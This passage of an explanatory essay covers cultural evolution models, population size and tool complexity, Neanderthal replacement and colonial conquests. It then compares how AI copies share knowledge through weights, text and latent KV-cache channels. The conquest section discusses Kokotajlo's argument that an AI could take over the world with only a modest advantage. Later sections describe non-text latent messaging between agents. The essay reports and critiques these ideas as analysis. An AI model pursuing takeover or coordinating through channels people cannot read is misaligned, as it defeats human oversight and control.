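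Henrich's model also lets a skill improve forever at the same rate, because α stays fixed as the skill gets better. *Fidelity and the Speed of the Treadmill* (Andersson and Törnberg, 2017) combines it with a second model, in which more complex skills are harder to copy, so complexity has a ceiling of −1/ln *q*, where *q* is copying fidelity. If we think of complexity as a number of steps, each of which a learner copies correctly with probability *q*, the ceiling is the number of steps at which the chance of getting them all right falls to about 37%. It is 9.5 steps at a fidelity of 0.90, 19.5 at 0.95 and 99.5 at 0.99, almost the same figures as for the lifetime of a skill.

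In the combined model, group size had much less effect than fidelity. When Andersson and Törnberg cut the population from 5,120 to 20, average complexity fell only from about 21 to 17. Size mattered mostly in small groups, and only if learners strongly preferred to copy the most skilled people. If this model is closer to the truth than Henrich's, slightly better copying is valuable even far above any threshold, since halving the errors roughly doubles the complexity a culture can sustain. Nobody has measured α or *q* for enough real skills to tell which model is closer.

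### How long is a generation?

These models measure progress per generation, regardless of how long a generation lasts. If people learn a skill once every 25 years and another kind of learner does so once a day, that learner goes through about 9,100 generations for each human one. With the same α, β and *N*, it would make about 9,100 times as much progress per year, which neither more intelligence nor better copying could easily match.

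Three things make the figure misleadingly large.

People learn from one another within a single generation. Henrich notes that the learners in the model could be the same toolmakers from one season to the next. A daily learning cycle is 365 times as fast as a yearly one.

Some knowledge also needs a slow physical test. A farmer who wants to know whether a new seed yields more has to wait for the harvest. If testing takes one year of each 25-year cycle, shrinking the other 24 years to a day makes the cycle only about 25 times shorter. The full speed-up applies only to things a learner can check by thinking or computing, such as a proof or software.

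A shorter cycle speeds up decay as well as growth. In the archaeological record that Henrich relied on, bone tools disappeared from Tasmania over about 4,500 years, or 180 human generations. At one generation a day, the same decline would take six months. So faster learning helps only a group that is already above the threshold.

### Did Tasmania lose its tools?

Henrich designed the model to explain the loss of tools in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the rising sea cut them off. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometers to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets, barbed spears and sewn bark canoes. At one Tasmanian site, Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000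 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Soon afterwards, bone tools disappeared. Over the same period, stone tools became somewhat finer.

The model can explain why one craft declined while another improved. Henrich estimated that about 800 Tasmanians were available to learn any one skill, counting adults of one sex and leaving out the oldest. In one of his examples, *N* falls from 4,000 to 1,000, which reduces a skill's gain per generation by 1.39β. An easy skill can still improve after this reduction, but a hard one starts to decay. The model also explains why lost skills didn't come back. Clever individuals may have reinvented them many times, but in a group below the threshold each reinvention would have faded again.

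Other researchers have argued that the Tasmanians stopped making things they didn't need in their climate. Henrich replied by comparing them with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, who lived on similar food in a colder place. The Fuegians had bows, nets, harpoons and sewn clothing. Making one of their arrows took 14 steps, seven tools and ten materials. There were also at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they had contact with the South American mainland. The comparison is strong evidence against the harsh climate as the explanation, but weaker evidence for the model, because two peoples on different continents differ in many other ways.

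The facts about Tasmania are also in dispute. Henrich acknowledged a suggestion that the old fish bones there, which others took as evidence of fishing, came from the stomachs of seals. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model* that models of this kind plainly contradict what we know about hunter-gatherers, and that Henrich's response to an earlier critique had not successfully defended the Tasmanian case. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) challenged both the models' assumptions and the archaeological record they are supposed to explain. According to a later review, the bone tools that disappeared were simple, and Tasmanians went on to make more complex things, including clothes and canoes. If that is right, it is nearly the opposite of Henrich's prediction that the hardest skills decay first. Tasmania is best treated as an illustration of how a skill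 could be lost, since a single disputed case can't show that the model is correct.

### Do larger populations have better tools?

A better test is to compare many societies, as Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd did with ten Pacific island groups in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). They counted the tools each group used to gather seafood around the time of early European contact, and scored each tool by its number of working parts. A stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. The larger populations, such as Hawaii's 275,000 people, had more kinds of tools, and their tools had more parts.

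Ten cases are very few, but *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, by Mark Collard and colleagues, compared 40 small-scale societies that farmed or herded. Population size explained 27% of the variation in how many tools they had and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts in those tools. The risk of running out of food, the main rival explanation, explained no significant further variation.

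The results are different among hunter-gatherers. *Tool use as adaptation* describes another study by Collard and colleagues, of North American groups between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries. It found signs that groups facing a greater risk of food shortage had richer toolkits, perhaps because specialized tools insure against one. In *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, Read concluded that neither the Tasmanian nor the Pacific data support Henrich's model.

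Kline and Boyd responded to the negative results from continents by pointing out that the earlier studies had no data on contact between groups. The model concerns people who learn from one another, and a band of 200 hunter-gatherers that trades and marries with its neighbors may be learning from thousands of people. Islands are a better test because the sea limits contact. This defense is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since a defender can explain away any small group with good tools by supposing it had unrecorded neighbors.

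The positive results are also hard to interpret, because better tools can feed more people, so a large population may be a result of good technology as well as its cause. Henrich accepted that population and technology affect each other. Even if population size does help, it may do so for reasons unrelated to copying the best person. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* lists some: a larger group contains more inventors, it is less likely to lose a tool because more people know how to make it, and contact between groups lets people combine their ideas.

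### What happens when researchers vary the group?

Experiments can separate cause from effect, because the researchers decide how many people each participant learns from. Two early experiments supported Henrich. Derex and colleagues (2013) had people design virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, and members of larger groups made better ones. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) taught people to edit images and tie knots, and those who could learn from as many as five others stayed more skilled.

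Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, noticed that both experiments had made it easy to find the best person to copy. Participants could see everyone's scores and choose whom to copy, and they usually looked only at the top scorer's work. Outside a laboratory, people don't always have scores to compare.

So Fay and colleagues removed the ranking. In their experiment, 543 students made paper planes and tried to make them fly as far as possible. Each chain ran for eight generations. Depending on the condition, students had to look at one, two or four planes from the previous generation, for the same length of time per plane. In another condition, students worked alone and built eight planes each.

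Larger groups started with the advantages they have in Henrich's model, since their planes varied more and their best plane flew farther. But they did not build on these advantages. Between the first generation and the eighth, flight distance rose by 1.21 meters in the chains where students saw one plane. It rose by only 0.22 meters where they saw two and fell by 0.23 meters where they saw four, and neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. Students working alone improved by 1.38 meters, but they had far more practice than anyone else.

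To find out why, judges who didn't know which condition each plane came from rated how closely it resembled the planes of the previous generation. Students in every condition tended to copy the planes that flew farthest, but the more planes they saw, the less accurately they copied. Fay and colleagues suspect that four designs were too much for working memory, though they note that planes in larger groups also had more folds, which may have made them harder to copy.

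Raising *N* also raised α here, although Henrich's formula treats the two as independent. Adding people helps only as long as learners can still find the best model and give it their full attention. In Andersson and Törnberg's simulation, too, group size had little effect unless learners strongly favored the most skilled. Fay and colleagues propose that the limit is human memory. A program that can store a thousand designs and sort them by flight distance wouldn't have that limit, so AIs might gain more from large numbers than people do, at least on tasks where somebody has measured the results.

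More contact isn't always better, even for learners with plenty of memory. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, reports that skills are more likely to accumulate in groups that are larger or only partially connected. This is probably because when everyone can see each other's work, they adopt the first good design and stop exploring. Partially connected groups develop different designs, which they can later combine. Combination was also the most productive kind of creativity in the main version of Lewis and Laland's simulation.

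### Can copying be too good?

If copying were perfect, α and β would both be zero in Henrich's formula and skill would never change. Progress depends on copiers differing from the person they copy and from one another, so anything that makes them more alike slows progress. In the earlier example, the skill of the group of 400 grew by 0.57 per generation after better teaching cut α to 6. If the same teaching also made learners' guesses slightly more uniform, so that β fell from 1 to 0.9, skill would instead fall by 0.09 per generation. Identical copies of one AI model would be an extreme case of this uniformity if they all made the same guesses.

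Accurate copying also preserves mistakes. In Lewis and Laland's simulation, when losses were rare and modifications frequent, the group accumulated many versions of each skill, including poor ones, and never settled on the best. In *When the City Speaks*, an experiment on how people describe routes through a city, participants adopted the kinds of words used in the directions they received and kept using them in a different environment. The words passed reliably from person to person, but the descriptions didn't become steadily better suited to the city over the generations.

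Researchers disagree about how much intelligence it takes to turn accurate copying into progress. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* cites experiments in which participants improved a technology just by copying successful solutions, without understanding why it worked. *Beyond social learning* (2021) argues that cumulative culture depends just as critically on cognitive flexibility, because someone has to produce the innovations.

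Both can be right, depending on how easy it is to recognize success. Anyone can measure how far a paper plane flies, so a group can improve its planes by trial, error and copying. The results of a medical theory or a plan for running a company may take years to appear and have several possible causes. Learners then have to judge for themselves which version to copy, and a group with poor judgment will spread errors as efficiently as discoveries.

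## When near-equals have met, did a small advantage decide the outcome?

If small differences in how groups learn can compound, the effects should show up where people with similar minds have met. The most famous case is the meeting of Neanderthals and modern humans. Neanderthals had lived in Europe and western Asia since at least 430,000 years ago, and they were gone by about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans spread into Europe.

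### How different were Neanderthals?

Nobody knows how much Neanderthals and modern humans differed in intelligence, or whether they differed at all. Neanderthal brains were about as big as ours. A Neanderthal skeleton from Kebara Cave in Israel has a hyoid, the small bone that anchors the tongue, shaped almost exactly like ours. Neanderthals also had the two changes that distinguish the human version of FOXP2, a protein that matters for speech, from the chimpanzee version. So they could probably speak, but we can't work out from a bone or a gene how complex their sentences were.

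The archaeological evidence is also ambiguous. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) describes Neanderthal remains from two Belgian caves. At Spy, the arrangement of the bones suggests that Neanderthals buried their dead, though some researchers doubt it. At Goyet, marks on the bones suggest cannibalism. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) notes that archaeologists first credited some finds to modern humans because the objects were complex, and that later work has reassessed them. Crediting complex objects to modern humans by default would make modern humans look cleverer whether or not they were.

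### Replacement without an advantage

Many researchers have reasoned that modern humans must have had some advantage, because otherwise Neanderthals would not have disappeared. Kolodny and Feldman built a model to show that this doesn't follow:

1. Modern humans live in Africa, and Neanderthals live in Europe and the Levant. Neither has any advantage.
2. At each step, a random band dies out, and an offshoot of another band in the same region takes over its territory. The species of that band makes no difference.
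3. Occasionally a modern band from Africa migrates north and has a chance of taking the empty territory instead.
4. This continues until one species is extinct.

Suppose Europe has room for 100 bands. A single modern human band that establishes itself there has a 1% chance that its descendants will eventually hold every territory. Usually its line dies out, but more bands keep arriving from Africa. If migration runs only in that direction, modern humans will eventually replace the Neanderthals, who can't return once they have died out.

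The model would still be wrong if replacement by chance took far longer than the two species overlapped. Kolodny and Feldman assumed an overlap of 12,000 years. With 5,000 people in bands of 50, chance alone could have led to replacement in that time if each territory changed hands at least about once every 500 years, or about 5% of the time per generation. Recorded rates among traditional societies are between 2% and 30% per generation, though these were larger groups that mostly farmed.

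Under the standard mathematics of such models, if modern bands were 5% more likely than Neanderthal bands to expand into an empty territory, each foothold would have a 4.8% chance of leading to complete replacement, instead of the 1% it would have with no advantage. The advantage would make replacement much faster, but with steady migration from Africa, modern humans would eventually replace Neanderthals even without it.

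Kolodny and Feldman offer this as a null hypothesis, to be ruled out before proposing a more complicated explanation. It doesn't show that modern humans had no advantage. It also assumes their larger population and their migrations, both of which could have resulted from better cooperation or better tools. A cultural lead could also have depended on population size, since Henrich's model implies that larger connected groups can sustain harder skills. But a large inborn advantage is hard to reconcile with the dates. Modern humans had reached the Levant by 120,000 years ago, and may have lived alongside Neanderthals there for tens of thousands of years before spreading into Europe.

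### Were modern humans better connected?

Some recent studies credit contact between groups where older accounts credited intelligence. In November 2026, ABC Color's *Un estudio vincula la expansión del Homo sapiens con la desaparición neandertal* reported that a University of Cantabria team had concluded that the spread of modern humans contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance and that connections between groups helped them survive environmental change.

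A 2025 preprint, *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal*, is probably an earlier version of the same work. It used climate data to estimate how many people each part of Europe could support between 55,000 and 30,000 years ago, then simulated bands living there. Changes in the food supply could not explain extinction throughout Europe. The arrival of modern humans made extinction more likely even when they had no built-in advantage. Populations of both species repeatedly grew and shrank, and their stability depended mainly on contact between groups.

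Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*, mapped where each species could have lived and how easily people could have moved between those areas. Good habitat survived the swings in climate, so they reject climate stress alone as the cause of the population replacement. In southeastern Europe, the connections between Neanderthal regions were weak, which would have left groups there more exposed to bad luck. Burke told ScienceAlert that such networks "act as a safety net" because people can exchange news about food and migrating animals, form partnerships and use a neighbor's territory in a crisis. Communication could plausibly have mattered in this way even if neither species was more intelligent. But the maps show only where contact would have been easy, and conversations leave no direct archaeological evidence.

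DNA gives more direct evidence, and it complicates the picture of isolated Neanderthals. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues analyzed 27 late Neanderthals from ten sites in Belgium and France and found none of the signs of mating between close relatives previously found in Neanderthals from the Altai mountains in Siberia, so these groups were either larger or better connected. Harmful mutations had not built up over time either. But *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* found that 20 of 22 late Neanderthals with known mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child, belonged to a single lineage. According to Live Science's *Major disruption in Neanderthal history*, the other lineages in Europe had died out around 65,000 years ago, long before modern humans settled there. Late Neanderthals may have been in regular contact with their neighbors and still have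 had a small total population.

The two species also had children together, and about 2% of the DNA of most people outside Africa comes from Neanderthals. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* shows how interbreeding could have made Neanderthals disappear without a contest. In the model, small groups of modern humans keep joining Neanderthal communities and having children there. In the simplest version, if newcomers make up 1% of the parents in each generation, the Neanderthal share of ancestry after *t* generations is 0.99 to the power *t*. That share halves in 69 generations and falls to about 5% in 300, or roughly 7,500 years.

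This can't have happened in Belgium and northern France, at least not in this simple form. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no recent modern human ancestry in the Neanderthals there, although modern humans were in the region from about 47,000 years ago. One possible reason is that the children of mixed couples stayed with their mothers in modern human groups. Platt and colleagues concluded that most of the interbreeding was between Neanderthal men and modern human women, according to Science Media Centre Spain.

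The historian Peter Sahlins, in *News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties* (2026), warns that theories of Neanderthal extinction often reflect the fears of the people who propose them. In the 2020s, an explanation based on social networks is clearly open to that suspicion. The evidence for it is respectable, but models in which neither Neanderthals nor modern humans have any advantage also fit the outcome, so we can't use the Neanderthals' fate to judge how much a small lead in intelligence or communication matters.

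### Conquest by small forces

The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century took years instead of millennia, and there is no reason to think the conquerors were more intelligent than the people they conquered. Daniel Kokotajlo compared three of these conquests in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), an essay for AI Impacts, and argued that an AI might be able to take over the world with abilities only somewhat better than its opponents'.

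| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Afonso in the Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Period** | 1519–1521 | From 1532 | 1506–1513 |
| **European force** | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the end | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| **Target** | Aztec empire of several million people | The larger Inca empire | Strategic ports |
| **Local allies** | 80,000–200,000 warriors | Some Inca generals | Rivals of local rulers |
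| **Epidemic** | During the campaign | Before he arrived | No part in his success |
| **Technology** | Steel armor, horses and guns, all new to the defenders | The same | Somewhat better ships, armor and cannons |

Cortés reached the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, and took the emperor hostage in his own palace. When a Spanish force twice the size of his landed to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of the capital then drove him out with heavy losses. He came back in 1521 with a huge army, roughly 1% of it Spanish and the rest from Tlaxcala and other cities. After winning, the Spanish broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

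Kokotajlo thinks that technology was important but not sufficient. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country far better. He says he is not an expert, but guesses that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of conquest. The Spanish had already taken the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent about a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa.

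Interpreters, whom the essay doesn't mention, were probably just as important. Cortés initially needed two. Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke the Aztecs' language, translated it into Maya, and Gerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard who had lived among the Maya after a shipwreck, translated the Maya into Spanish. Talking this way must have been slow and imprecise, but it let Cortés learn which cities resented Aztec rule and make offers to all of them. He needed access to the right people, and faster or more precise communication would have added little.

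Pizarro also knew about Cortés's conquest of Mexico and could copy his method of seizing the ruler, while the Inca emperor Atahualpa seems to have heard nothing about Mexico. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, Atahualpa had some 40,000 men nearby and felt he had little to fear.

### Disease, luck and horses

Smallpox is the most common objection to treating these conquests as the work of a small advantage. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives the epidemic in Tenochtitlán as much credit for the city's fall as Spanish arms and strategy. In Peru, smallpox had killed an emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war over the throne that Pizarro exploited.

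In the comments on the essay, Kokotajlo replied that smallpox struck Mexico only after Cortés had taken and lost the capital, that it killed his local allies as well, and that he still had to fight his way in against an enormous army. Afonso had no help from disease. These are good points about the timing, but they don't show how the campaigns would have gone without the epidemics.

The main disagreement is about what an epidemic does to a state. An empire that lost nine-tenths of its people would still have outnumbered the Spaniards many times over, but the survivors may have been unable to act together if the dead included the ruler, the officers and the people who brought in the harvest. In that case, the conquests show that a small organized group can defeat a much larger disorganized one. This is a weaker conclusion than Kokotajlo's, because somebody or something has to cause the disorder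 first, but it is still relevant to an AI whose main advantage is coordination.

Kokotajlo also anticipated the charge that he had picked only the successes. He argues that three conquerors from one small region within a few decades are unlikely to be a coincidence, and he had predicted that a third case existed before he found Afonso. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that the conquerors were just lucky, but someone who searches for another success will tend to find one. Expeditions with similar advantages also failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander whom Cortés had defeated on the coast, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528. They had horses, steel and guns, but they found no empire to seize and few allies, and only four of them survived. Afonso failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513.

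The technological lead may also have been larger than Kokotajlo allows, at least in the Americas. Cavalry and iron weapons had been common in Europe and Asia for some two thousand years, and defenders who had never seen a horse had no time to learn how to stop a charge. In the Indian Ocean, local fleets found Portuguese warships very hard to beat. The conquerors had inherited this equipment from a network of societies stretching from Portugal to China, the source of gunpowder. They had a large lead in knowledge learned from others, though no measurable lead in intelligence. For AI, this supports the idea that a party can win without being smarter, but not that it can win without being far ahead in something.

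### What does a higher IQ buy?

Living people differ widely in ability, considering how similar their brains are. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 finding that a laboratory's top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as its least productive. In one round of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and at least one scored 100. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for the world champion, and chess programs took roughly forty years to go from 1,300 to 2,800.

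AI Impacts warns against concluding much from this, because practice and harmful mutations each explain some of the variation. We can learn little from those mutations about how hard it would be to build a better brain, just as we learn little about how to improve a machine by breaking a random part of it.

Chess shows how a small edge can decide an outcome. A player whose rating is *d* points higher can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, which is 64% for a lead of 100 points. If we ignore draws, that player wins a match of 11 games about 83% of the time and a match of 101 games more than 99% of the time. Small advantages become decisive when the contest repeats many times, the rules stay the same and neither side starts with more pieces.

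Outside games, people rarely compete on those terms. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that intelligence is one advantage among many, alongside money, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy. She notes that people with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She also notes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world", and that elected politicians are only somewhat more intelligent than their voters.

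Grace's income range matches the one that the economist Jay Zagorsky reported in 2007 from a survey of about 7,400 Americans in their forties. That range is in 2004 dollars and equals roughly $10,000 to $32,000 in 2026. Zagorsky found no clear relationship between IQ and wealth after allowing for other factors. More recent evidence suggests that the benefits of higher ability level off. In 2023, Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on military entrance tests. Wages rose with ability up to about €60,000 a year. Above that level, men who earned more were no more able, and the top 1% scored slightly worse than those just below them.

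Grace also compares elephants with gnats, which elephants don't rule. This is a good objection to the claim that the smarter species always wins, but it is less relevant to a species that communicates well. Elephants pass on some knowledge, such as where to find water, but they don't accumulate inventions, so an elephant that thought of a way to control gnats could do very little with it. People do accumulate inventions, and have drained marshes and sprayed insecticide to control gnats, with mixed results.

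### Why people are an imperfect test

People in the same society draw on the same stock of knowledge. A brilliant person and an average one can buy the same phone, see the same doctors and look up the same facts, so an extra 30 IQ points gives the brilliant person a larger share of what everyone has built. Other people also get most of the benefit from what clever people add to that stock. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations. Income is therefore a poor measure of what intelligence can change, though a better measure of the power it gives an individual.

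Comparisons between countries suggest that the effect on a whole society may be larger. The economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann found that, between 1960 and 2000, economies grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in countries whose students scored one standard deviation higher on international mathematics and science tests. Over forty years, that extra growth more than doubles a country's income relative to others. In a later comparison of individual workers, Hanushek and colleagues found that those who scored one standard deviation higher in numeracy earned only about 18% more. Skill probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because countries with good schools also tend to have other things that help growth, and the tests measure learning as well as intelligence. But it makes sense for skilled people to be worth more when the people around them are skilled too.

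People also can't copy themselves. Someone slightly better than every rival at negotiating can attend only one meeting at a time, and most of that skill is lost when they die. If a program had the same slight edge, its owner could run it in ten thousand meetings at once. People can't merge what they have learned either. Two experts who want to combine their knowledge have to spend years teaching each other, and each will misunderstand some of it.

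So the income figures measure how much a modest lead in intelligence helps one person acting alone, in a society where nearly everyone has access to the same knowledge. Mensa comes a little closer to testing a group, but its members share only a test score, not memories, a plan or any particular reason to want power. No human group has ever provided a proper test, which would need thousands of people with the same small advantage who knew everything the others knew and worked towards one goal.

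## How do AIs share what they know, and how does that compare with language?

Copies of an AI model come closer than any human group to knowing everything the others know. How close they come depends on how they share knowledge. Engineers can copy a model's weights, pool what many copies learn in training, or merge models that were trained separately. These methods all change the weights, so the effect lasts. AIs can also leave each other written notes or pass on intermediate results from their computations, but these help only while the receiving model has access to them.

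### Copying a trained model

A computer copies a model's weights like any other file. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up two terabytes. Links between chips in AI servers reach 450 gigabytes per second, fast enough to copy the weights in less than five seconds. Over Wi-Fi at 300 megabits per second, copying them takes about 15 hours. The copy has every skill of the original, including any that nobody could put into words. Companies rely on such copies whenever they run one model for many users at once.

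But a thousand identical copies know no more than one. The group knows more only if its members have different experiences and can combine what they learn.

### Pooling what many copies learn

AI companies combine experience in this way during training:

1. Many identical copies of a model each process a different batch of text.
2. Each copy computes how its weights should change to predict its own batch better.
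3. The computers average these changes, weight by weight.
4. Every copy applies the average, so they are all identical again, and the cycle repeats.

If one copy's text implies raising a weight by 0.003 and another's implies lowering it by 0.001, both copies apply the average and raise it by 0.001. When the batches are the same size, this is exactly the change one copy would have made after processing all the text itself, so each copy learns from text it never saw.

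Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, sees the ability to share knowledge directly as a basic advantage of digital minds over brains. According to the summary of his 2023 Toronto lecture, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, what an analog, brain-like machine learns is "mortal" because it depends on one particular piece of hardware. No two brains have the same neurons, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's head, and people have to teach each other instead. Digital copies can share what they learn by averaging their connection strengths. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he estimated that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they do this. In his abstract for the University of Bristol's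 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he calls them "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information".

In the MIT abstract for *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) concluded that digital computation is probably far better than people at acquiring knowledge and may soon be much more intelligent. Digital models can pool what they learn, which helps explain how one chatbot can know something about nearly every subject. The conclusion about intelligence is less secure. Hinton says chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person, but companies train them on trillions of words, while a person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million by adulthood. Chatbots therefore seem to learn less per word than people do. Pooling makes up for this by letting them learn from far more data, but it helps much less in fields where little data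 exists.

### Merging models that trained apart

Averaging works so well in training because the copies start every round identical. Two networks trained separately from scratch may store the same skill in different places. If one network's first neuron responds to cats and its second to dogs, and the other network has them the other way round, averaging the two produces two neurons that each respond weakly to both. In 2022, Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues showed that reordering one network's neurons to match the other's can sometimes solve this.

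Models that share a starting point are easier to merge. Also in 2022, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged several versions of an image model, each trained a little differently from the same original. The averaged model was often more accurate than the best single version. Developers of open-weight models now merge them routinely, but the results are still unpredictable when skills conflict. If training on one task raises a certain weight by 0.4 and training on another lowers it by 0.4, averaging returns the weight to its original value, and the merged model may do both tasks worse than the models it was made from.

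### Written notes

AI agents mostly communicate in text, as Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) note in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack*. A coding agent might record in a shared file what it has tried and what failed, and hundreds of other instances can then read it. The words arrive exactly as written, but the writer may have left out something important, and a reader may misunderstand the rest. Text also works between any two models, and people can check it.

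A model can read quickly because it processes many tokens at once, but it has to write them one at a time. Rossi and colleagues gave three agents different Wikipedia pages to read and had them report to a fourth. With a model of 8 billion weights, processing the pages and writing the three reports took a median of 73 seconds. Zhang and Emu (2026) point out in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* that text also loses information, because it records only the words a model chose and not the alternatives it represented.

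### Passing internal states directly

When a language model reads a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key helps the model find the token again when it becomes relevant, and the value is the information the model then takes from it. The model stores these lists in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to reread the text for every new word. An identical model that receives the cache can continue as though it had read the text.

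Different models store their caches in different formats. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a separate network to translate between them. Both models read the question, and the translator converts the sender's cache and adds the result to the receiver's own. The weights of the two language models stay fixed. Across three senders and four multiple-choice tests, this was 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points more accurate on average than having the sender write out an analysis. On a general-knowledge test, one pair of small models performed as follows:

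| | Accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 35.5% | 0.29 seconds |
| With a text message | 41.0% | 1.52 seconds |
| With the sender's cache | 42.9% | 0.40 seconds |

The translator had 478 million weights, nearly as many as the receiver, and it worked for only one sender and one receiver. Ten different models would need 90 such translators for each to send to every other. Later methods use a smaller translator or none. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) reduced the translator from 956 megabytes to 13 and let the two models read different material. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) needs no trained translator, but it works only for models whose caches have the same dimensions, and its experiments used models that split text into tokens in the same way.

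Copies of the same model can pass internal states to each other without converting them to text. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which four copies act as planner, critic, refiner and solver. The planner feeds its last internal state back in as its next input, repeats this for up to 80 steps without writing any text, and passes its cache to the critic. The critic and refiner do the same, and only the solver writes text. Zou and colleagues reported an average accuracy gain of 14.6% over a single model, but most of that came from using a team. The gain over a team that exchanged text was 2.8%, or 4.6% in a second arrangement where specialists reported to a summarizer. Both arrangements were about four times as fast as teams that exchanged text.

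### How the rates compare

CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, by Christophe Coupé and colleagues, found that 17 languages all convey about 39 bits per second. Speakers of some languages produce more syllables per second, but each syllable carries less information.

In Fu and colleagues' experiment, a small model wrote 80 tokens in 1.3 seconds. An English speaker at 150 words a minute produces the equivalent of about 3.3 tokens per second, so the model wrote roughly 18 times as fast as a person talks. The other channels look far more impressive:

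| Channel | Raw capacity | Time a person would need to speak as many bits |
|---|---|---|
| Human speech | 39 bits per second | – |
| Small model writing text | About 700 bits per second | 18 seconds for each second of writing |
| One internal state of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits | 131,072 bits per token | 56 minutes |
| Full KV cache of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model | 1.18 million bits per token | 8.4 hours |
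| One round of averaging across a trillion weights | About a trillion bits | About 800 years |

The large figures measure the size of the message, which can be thousands of times greater than the information in it. A token is a choice from a list of perhaps 150,000, so it can carry at most about 17 bits. The model computes a million bits of cache from that token and the text before it. An identical model with the same text could compute the same cache, so sending it saves computation but adds no information. The silent steps in LatentMAS also add no information, because they involve no random choices. Zou and colleagues calculated that silent reasoning in Qwen3-8B could in theory be 377 times as efficient as text, but the measured speed-up was about fourfold.

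A sending model's internal states can reflect knowledge that a different, receiving model lacks, but ordinary models leave most of the capacity of these states unused. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) stored 1,568 tokens in a single list of numbers by searching for a list from which a model could reproduce the text. The usual compression methods rarely exceed a ratio of ten to one without losing information.

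Sending everything can also overwhelm the receiver. In the experiment with the Wikipedia pages, the agents together read at least 120,000 tokens, which take up about half a megabyte as text but nearly 18 gigabytes as cache for Qwen3-8B. With the full caches loaded, the receiver never had enough room to write its answer.

### Does the receiver use the message?

A receiver could do better after getting a message without using anything in it. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Draft-KV* by replacing each message with one about an unrelated question. Cache-to-Cache had raised accuracy by up to 15.4 points over the receiver alone, and nearly all of this gain remained after the swap. Across five tests of Cache-to-Cache and LatentMAS, the right message never added more than 0.6 points over the unrelated one. A 30-point increase in the sender's own accuracy raised the pair's by only 3.5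 points. Most of the improvement apparently came from training the translator, which had learned to make the receiver better at the kind of questions tested, whatever the sender contributed.

Fu and colleagues' own results were an early sign of this. When they used a second copy of the receiver as the sender, the pair scored 42.2% on the general-knowledge test, almost as high as the 42.9% scored when the sender was a different model.

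Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, examined LatentMAS by keeping the agents' roles and instructions and removing only the silent messages. Average accuracy over seven tests was higher without them:

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| Team instructions, no messages | 79.2% | 81.6% |
| Silent messages | 72.9% | 64.2% |
| Text messages | 80.6% | 83.0% |

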